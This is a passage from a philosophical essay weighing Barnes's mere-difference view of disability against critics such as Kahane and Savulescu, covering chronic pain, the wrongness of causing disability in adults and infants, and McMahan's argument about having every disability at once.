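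Forsdyke (2025), in *Well-Being, Pain and the Mere-Difference View of Disability*, objects that minorities can be mistaken too. He imagines a community whose members encourage one another to starve themselves to be thin and insist that this is good for them. The example does little to weaken Barnes's argument, because she allows for error when there are very good reasons to suspect it, and the medical evidence about starvation provides such reasons. Disagreement among disabled people is a bigger problem for her. An inductive argument for believing disabled people is also an argument for believing those who say their disability makes their lives worse.

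### Chronic pain

Many of those people are in constant pain. In *The Minority Body* Barnes quotes LaSpina, a disabled woman who is proud of her disability despite the chronic pain it causes, much as she is proud of being Italian despite the mafia. Forsdyke compares her with the philosopher Nadelhoffer, who describes his own chronic pain in *Chronic Pain, Mere-Differences, and Disability Variantism* (2022). Nadelhoffer says he would "pay any price for" a treatment, even one that took years off his life. Forsdyke also cites his figure that 30 per cent of people with chronic pain struggle with suicidal thoughts.

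Barnes can accept that pain is a local harm and still ask whether it makes a life worse overall. Perhaps, as LaSpina's remarks suggest, the pain is part of who someone is, or has strengthened their character. Forsdyke replies by asking what happens as the pain increases. A woman whose pain is usually two out of ten can take part in disability culture, and she gains nothing more from that culture if her pain rises to nine. Pain may build character up to a point, but it's hard to believe that each further increase builds enough to make up for the added pain. This is the best argument in his paper because it doesn't require anyone to guess from outside what disabled life is like. Barnes herself also says that, if hedonism is true, a painful disability is neutral only if pleasures accompany the pains.

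A defender of the mere-difference view might instead say that only the pain a disability causes is bad, not the disability itself. This reply works better for some conditions than others. Better drugs might relieve the pain of a man with a spinal injury while leaving him paralysed. But some people are disabled by constant pain, and without it they would have no disability left to call neutral. Forsdyke adds that good painkillers would at most make such conditions neutral in future, and would do nothing for people who have already lived with them.

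Barnes's later remarks on health make these cases harder for her. In 2020 she wrote that a mere-difference view of health disparities "would be a disaster", since poor health is plainly worse than vibrant health. She also said that many disabilities damage health or partly consist of health problems. She still holds that someone in poor health can have high well-being, and that many disabled people are very healthy. But if rheumatoid arthritis is bad as an illness, it is hard to see how it could be neutral as a disability, since the same inflamed joints make it both.

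### Whether one verdict can cover every disability

None of this would trouble Barnes if she only had to show that disability doesn't *always* make people worse off. She usually describes her opponents as holding that disability makes people worse off by itself, intrinsically or automatically, and LaSpina's case is enough to refute that. In *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* Crawley argues that this is the wrong target. He uses his questions about instrumentality and probability to distinguish six versions of the view. On three of them disability is always bad for well-being, and on the other three it typically is. He thinks that a charitable reading of the view requires "typically", because a single exception would refute any "always" version and because writers such as Peter Singer and Jonathan Glover openly allow exceptions.

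He also thinks the view should be about well-being all things considered, not just about whether disability is bad in itself. Suppose a recluse acquires a painful disability and through it finds friends in the disabled community, while another man acquires a painless one and becomes depressed because his view of himself has changed. If these effects were typical, it would be misleading to call the painless condition the better one to have, and a health service that funded treatment on that basis might help the wrong patients first. Crawley ends up claiming that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without it. Apart from the baseline, this is close to what Kahane and Savulescu believe, and Barnes's criticisms of the stronger claim do not refute it.

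The probabilistic claim is problematic because likelihood depends on how we group the cases. Suppose nine in ten disabilities were neutral and the tenth were dreadful. If we knew only that a stranger was disabled, we would have reason to expect a somewhat worse life, but we would lose that reason on learning that the stranger had one of the neutral nine. A claim about the likely effect of disability in general therefore tells us little about deafness or achondroplasia. Kahane and Savulescu say that *most* disabilities are likely to lower well-being, so they would have to defend their claim one condition at a time.

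Forsdyke and Nadelhoffer both conclude that no single judgment fits every case of disability. Forsdyke thinks that the value of a disability can vary between conditions, between people with the same condition, and even between stages of one person's life. Cooper concludes that being deaf is plausibly good for some deaf people and not for others. Barnes partly agrees with them, since she allows that some individual disabilities may be bad differences, but she is reluctant to say which ones because people have so often been wrong about minorities. Her caution makes sense for deafness from birth, since many deaf people say that their lives go well and hearing people have little basis for contradicting them. It makes much less sense for severe chronic pain, because many of the people who urge us to call the condition bad have it themselves.

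## What the wrongness of causing disability shows

Many people would hesitate to say how well deaf people's lives go but have no doubt that it would be wrong to deafen someone. Kahane and Savulescu base the main argument of their 2016 paper on this conviction. They hold that critics of the mere-difference view may use the conviction as a premise in the causation-based objection, and that Barnes's reasons for thinking it wrong to cause disability fail to account for it. Barnes published her reply in the journal *Res Philosophica* in January 2016, three months before their paper appeared in print. She quotes from a draft on academia.edu, so the printed wording of the passages she discusses may differ.

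### Objections that rest on a disputed premise

Kahane and Savulescu compare the causation-based objection with some familiar objections in moral philosophy. If morality is a myth, then it isn't wrong to torture infants for fun. If moral relativism is true, then morality requires some people to practise female genital mutilation. If utilitarianism is true, we may have to torture an innocent person whenever that produces more utility overall. In each case, the critic points out a consequence of the theory, expects the audience to find it unacceptable, and concludes that the theory is false. A determined utilitarian can accept the torture, but few philosophers would call the objection worthless for that reason. Kahane and Savulescu think Barnes breaks with this ordinary practice when she asks that the causation-based objection have "independent traction", and they say she accuses its defenders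 of begging the question.

Barnes answers that the phrase "question-begging" appears nowhere in her 2014 paper. She agrees that the objection does not beg the question, and that an objection can usually rely on premises the other side rejects. She also lets critics appeal to real differences between disability and sexuality, such as the medical care that many disabled people need. She rules out only the unsupported assumption that disability by itself is detrimental, because people have so often been wrong to dismiss the testimony of marginalized groups.

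She is right about the phrase, and the published abstract still attributes the charge to her. But the misreading is mild. In 2014 she wrote that the objection tries to find consequences that are implausible "even by the lights of its defenders", and faulted it for not finding any. A reader could easily think she was demanding such consequences from objections in general. Andrić and Wündisch note in *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* that she spent only a paragraph on her reasons for discounting common intuitions about disability.

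Andrić and Wündisch also think that she overstates what the objection's defenders were trying to do. They openly rely on common sense, and they are addressing people who hold the mere-difference view without having noticed what follows from it. The objection can't persuade someone who has noticed these consequences and accepts them. This seems to be the right account of the objection's purpose, and if so, Kahane and Savulescu are right on the general point about method.

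Their examples are less helpful to them than they look, however. People don't need to reject utilitarianism before they think torture is wrong, but they may well think it wrong to deafen a baby because they believe deafness is bad for the child. If so, their conviction about the act is no more secure than their belief about deafness, and can't give that belief much support. Kahane and Savulescu need the conviction to have some other source, or at least to be firmer than the belief. They say that even some people attracted to the mere-difference view share the conviction, so it matters why those people think causing disability is wrong.

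### Whether one reason explains every case

According to Kahane and Savulescu, the only reason people think it is wrong to cause disability is that it lowers the victim's well-being. Barnes appeals instead to consent, transition costs and non-interference. Kahane and Savulescu object that each of these factors is missing from some cases in which causing disability still seems wrong, and that she has no systematic alternative to the well-being explanation.

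Barnes replies that a defender of her view should not expect a single explanation of why causing disability is wrong, because the cases differ. They can involve a stranger or a parent, an adult who refuses or an infant who can't, and more or less stigma afterwards. This reply is reasonable, though limited. Breaking into a house is wrong partly because it frightens people and partly because the house isn't the burglar's, and nobody concludes that one of these isn't a real reason. Relying on several partial explanations is a problem only if they fail to cover a case that people still confidently judge to be wrong.

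In Kahane and Savulescu's example of such a case, a woman unknowingly puts herself at great risk of becoming seriously disabled, and a bystander who sees the danger and could easily prevent it does nothing. The bystander has not interfered with anyone, yet most people would say that he acts wrongly. Barnes fairly complains that the draft attributes a response to her although she had never discussed the case. Her actual response relies on transition costs. Becoming disabled can be a serious harm, so the bystander should step in, as he should for any such harm he can easily prevent.

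Ness and Barclay (2023), in *Disability, Transition Costs, and the Things That Really Matter*, give the same answer and explain why the harm is so large. Most disabilities are what they call high-impact traits, which shape much of a person's life. A woman who becomes deaf partly loses access to her native language, and may have to learn a new one that her partner and friends don't know. The good things about deafness come slowly, because at first she will think mostly about what she has lost, it takes years to learn to sign well, and her brain needs time to put its hearing regions to other uses.

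They also cite two studies. Stensman followed 17 people with spinal cord injuries for four and a half years. Five reported a consistently high quality of life, six coped well after a difficult start, two reported an unstable quality of life and four a consistently low one. In a larger study, Oswald and Powdthavee found that people who became disabled later recovered 30 to 50 per cent of the mental well-being they had lost. These figures support the claim that transition costs are heavy, but in the second study at least half the loss remained. Ness and Barclay suggest that prejudice, poor accommodation, chronic pain and incomplete adjustment could explain the remaining loss. Kahane and Savulescu would attribute some of it to the disability itself, and the figures don't show who is right.

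Transition costs also help answer an objection about consent. Bognar (2015), in *Is disability mere difference?*, observes that most people would hesitate to disable even a person who had agreed to it, and suggests that this is because disability is a serious harm. Ness and Barclay reply that people normally accept a long and painful upheaval only to gain something better, as when they become parents or change careers. If disability is typically neutral, a friend has good reason to ask why anyone would go through so much to end up no better off.

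To isolate the disability, they imagine a consenting adult and a magic crystal ball that reveals few or no transition costs. They no longer find it wrong to disable this person, though they distrust intuitions about cases so far from real life. The case doesn't settle much, because Kahane and Savulescu could also permit the act, on the ground that competent adults may choose to make themselves worse off.

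Ness and Barclay argue that removing a disability is disruptive too. They describe Mike May, who lost his sight at three and regained it through surgery at 46. He found the first months exhausting because of what he called "information overload". They think that cures usually disrupt lives less, for reasons that don't imply that disability is bad. A deaf man who gains hearing can still sign with his friends, but a hearing man who goes deaf can no longer chat with his friends as he used to. People who have a cure have nearly always chosen it, and they move into a society that suits nondisabled people. So for adults, Barnes's side has a good explanation of the common conviction, and Kahane and Savulescu have not shown that this explanation leaves out anything important.

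### Infants and fetuses

Ness and Barclay concede that transition costs can't explain why it is wrong to disable a fetus or a newborn. *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, concludes that in a number of cases neither transition costs nor non-interference explains the wrong, so the mere-difference view may still permit people to inflict disability. Most of the cases that are difficult for Barnes come from the start of life, where she has to rely almost entirely on non-interference.

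Barnes tested the principle in 2014 with two cases about a mother, Cara, and her six-month-old baby, Daisy. In *Disabled Baby*, Cara values disability as part of human diversity and has good reason to think that Daisy would grow up happy and well educated if disabled. She has Daisy undergo a painless procedure that permanently disables her. In *Reverse Disabled Baby*, Daisy is already disabled, and Cara has her treated so that she will grow up nondisabled. Most people condemn Cara in the first case and praise her in the second, but Barnes faults her in both.

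Andrić and Wündisch point out that the causation-based objection needs only one class of cases like this. McMahan, one of its main defenders, had already listed the reasons Barnes uses to explain why causing disability is often wrong, so in their view her laser case is only a prelude. They then examine an argument Barnes considered but did not finally accept, that making Daisy disabled is worse because it exposes her to more risk. They say any risk that comes from injustice is irrelevant, because the mere-difference view is about a just society. Any other extra risk requires an explanation of how disability can carry it and still be neutral on average. Disabled lives might vary more widely around the same average, but Andrić and Wündisch call this "woefully ad hoc", since nothing suggests that unusually good lives would balance the unusually bad ones.

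The part of this argument about injustice is less damaging to Barnes than Kahane and Savulescu suppose. People formed their convictions about disabling babies in a world where disabled children face prejudice and poor schools. If those facts can explain the convictions, the convictions are not evidence about a just society. To rule out that explanation, a critic can ask people to imagine Daisy growing up in a just society, but should be less confident in their answers, since nobody has lived in one.

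In another of Kahane and Savulescu's cases, a natural process is about to disable a fetus, and someone could prevent it. They think that if non-interference implies anything here, it implies that we should leave the fetus alone. Barnes says she had not discussed this case either, and that her view doesn't require any particular verdict. One might treat a virus differently from a genetic abnormality, and the answer may depend on whether causing something is worse than failing to prevent it. She adds that whatever makes it wrong to disable a fetus might also make it wrong to let something else do so.

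This is the least satisfying of Barnes's answers. A principle against altering children gives a doctor no obvious reason to stop a virus. Barnes could widen the principle to protect a child's own development from any outside disruption. The doctor would then have a reason to treat a fetus if an infection was about to deafen it, but not if a gene was, although the child would end up equally deaf in either case. Prejudice can be a reason to treat in both cases, as can pain or a shorter life where the condition causes them. Without such a reason, the mere-difference view does not clearly support a treatment that most people think the doctor should provide.

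Kahane and Savulescu close with drugs taken in pregnancy. They think it would be wrong for a woman to take thalidomide for morning sickness knowing that it would seriously deform her child's limbs, or to take a drug that would make her child deaf and blind. They add that, contrary to Barnes, these convictions are powerful grounds for rejecting the mere-difference view. Barnes protests that she shares the convictions and spent a whole section of her 2014 paper explaining them, so they do not contradict her. But she misses their point, which is that the convictions count against her view, and she does deny that they do.

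Her other reply is that thalidomide is a bad example. About 40 per cent of the affected infants died within a year of birth, around 4,000 children by World Health Organization estimates, and the drug also caused an unknown number of miscarriages. People can regard these deaths as a tragedy without thinking that disability is bad. Singer claimed that, on the mere-difference view, pregnant women would not need folic acid. She similarly replies that folic acid also prevents conditions that kill infants.

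That answers the thalidomide example, but the drug that makes a child deaf and blind need not kill anyone. Barnes can still condemn the woman who takes it, because she drastically alters her child's development to relieve her own nausea. But suppose the same pill instead gave hearing to a fetus that would otherwise be born deaf. Non-interference counts against taking this pill too, yet most people would consider the side effect lucky. Cases with this structure are Kahane and Savulescu's best evidence in the exchange, because consent and transition costs can't explain why people judge the two side effects differently, and non-interference counts against doing so.

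Ness and Barclay respond by giving up part of the common conviction. They argue that even if disability makes people somewhat worse off, parents need not maximize their children's well-being. Few people object when parents move house or skip music lessons to save money. Most prospective parents who consider having a disabled child are disabled themselves, and may want to share a language or a community with the child. Ness and Barclay think such reasons could sometimes outweigh a loss of well-being. This argument may justify deaf parents' choice to select a deaf embryo, but it is harder to extend to deafening a hearing baby, which takes away something the baby already has. The comparison with music lessons also works only if the loss from disability is modest, and Kahane and Savulescu say it is usually considerable.

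### Degrees of wrongness

Several of the remaining charges concern views that Kahane and Savulescu say Barnes holds or must hold. They argue in their draft that a defender of the mere-difference view must say it is wrong to make a deaf child hearing, or even to remove very severe intellectual and bodily disabilities, and *just as* wrong as causing those disabilities. Barnes answers that in 2014 she discussed only what is permissible, not how wrong one act is compared with another, and that she had expressly said the view entails no particular position on causing versus removing disability. The passages she quotes support this. She adds that someone might think it wrong either to make an intersex child female or to make a female child intersex, and still think the second is worse because of how other people would treat the child.

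Prejudice can explain why deafening a baby is worse than giving a deaf baby hearing, but only where prejudice exists. In a fully accommodating society, it is hard to see what would make deafening the baby worse if neither deafness nor hearing is better to have. Kahane and Savulescu were therefore wrong about what Barnes had said, but they had found a real difficulty for her.

Kahane and Savulescu also claim that Barnes can't say it is worse to make an autonomous person severely cognitively disabled than to make that person deaf or remove a limb. Barnes has a good answer to this, which is that on many theories of personal identity, such damage would end one person's existence and bring another into being. Even if it didn't, it would destroy the person's projects and alter their personality, which losing an arm need not do. She could have added that the mere-difference view, as she states it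 in her book, covers only physical disability. The comparison is harder for her to explain in the case of newborns, who have no projects or formed personality. The natural explanation of why cognitive damage is worse for a newborn is that it will lower the child's well-being more, and Kahane and Savulescu could ask why the same kind of explanation is ruled out for deafness.

Two other attributions are mistaken. The draft lists, among implications that Barnes "considers and endorses", that prospective parents may cause a conceived child to be severely disabled, perhaps even for frivolous reasons, but she had condemned frivolous choices of this kind. The draft also attributes to her the view that the money and effort spent on preventing or removing disability are unjustified. She had said that there is nothing wrong with research into cures, which matters to disabled people who want one. She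 objected to treating cures as the ultimate solution to disabled people's problems. Ness and Barclay repeat her example of a documentary whose subjects had muscular dystrophy and would have preferred more of the money to go to better wheelchairs and accessible jobs.

### Several disabilities at once

Andrić and Wündisch look for arguments that would move someone who has no intuitions about disability, or distrusts them. They think Kahane and Savulescu don't attempt to give such arguments. Barnes had said that any counterintuitive commitments of the mere-difference view must at least be principled and consistent. Andrić and Wündisch reply that plenty of fanatical doctrines are principled and consistent. They would also require the view to fit basic convictions that prejudice against disabled people could not have produced, such as the conviction that early death is bad. Some disabilities shorten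 life, so the view would have to exclude those disabilities.

They also think the view is improbably precise. Blindness, deafness and paralysis have little in common, yet each would have to leave people about as well off as before. If we imagined a long list of strange new abilities, we wouldn't expect every one to be neutral. This argument works against anyone who says that each disability is neutral on average. It has less force against Barnes, who allows that some disabilities may be bad. But every exception she allows makes her view less informative about any particular condition.

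Kahane and Savulescu take one argument from McMahan, who asked what would follow if one person had every disability at once. If each disability were neutral, the combination should be neutral too. McMahan could not believe that such a person's life would be no worse than most, or worse only because of how society treated them. He concluded that each disability is an obstacle to well-being, even if people often overcome it. David Wasserman and Adrienne Asch disagree because they think a blind woman's other senses are enough for her to live as full a life as anyone.

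McMahan's inference fails, as an analogy with kidneys shows. A person with one healthy kidney can be as well as a person with two, but losing both is fatal without treatment. The harm of losing both shows that a person with one kidney has lost a spare, but not that losing one makes anybody ill. Andrić and Wündisch make a similar point about disability. They argue that even if Wasserman and Asch are right about well-being, a disability removes some ways of getting the good things in life, and one of those might have been the only way that worked for a particular person. They infer that there is reason not to cause disability, and that something like the bad-difference view is correct.

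Barnes could also use the argument about risk to justify treating Daisy's two operations differently. Deafening a baby removes a spare sense, while giving a deaf baby hearing adds one, and she can say this without claiming that most deaf people are worse off. But she would have to admit that deafness carries a risk to well-being even in a just society, which would bring her much closer to Kahane and Savulescu's claim about likelihood.
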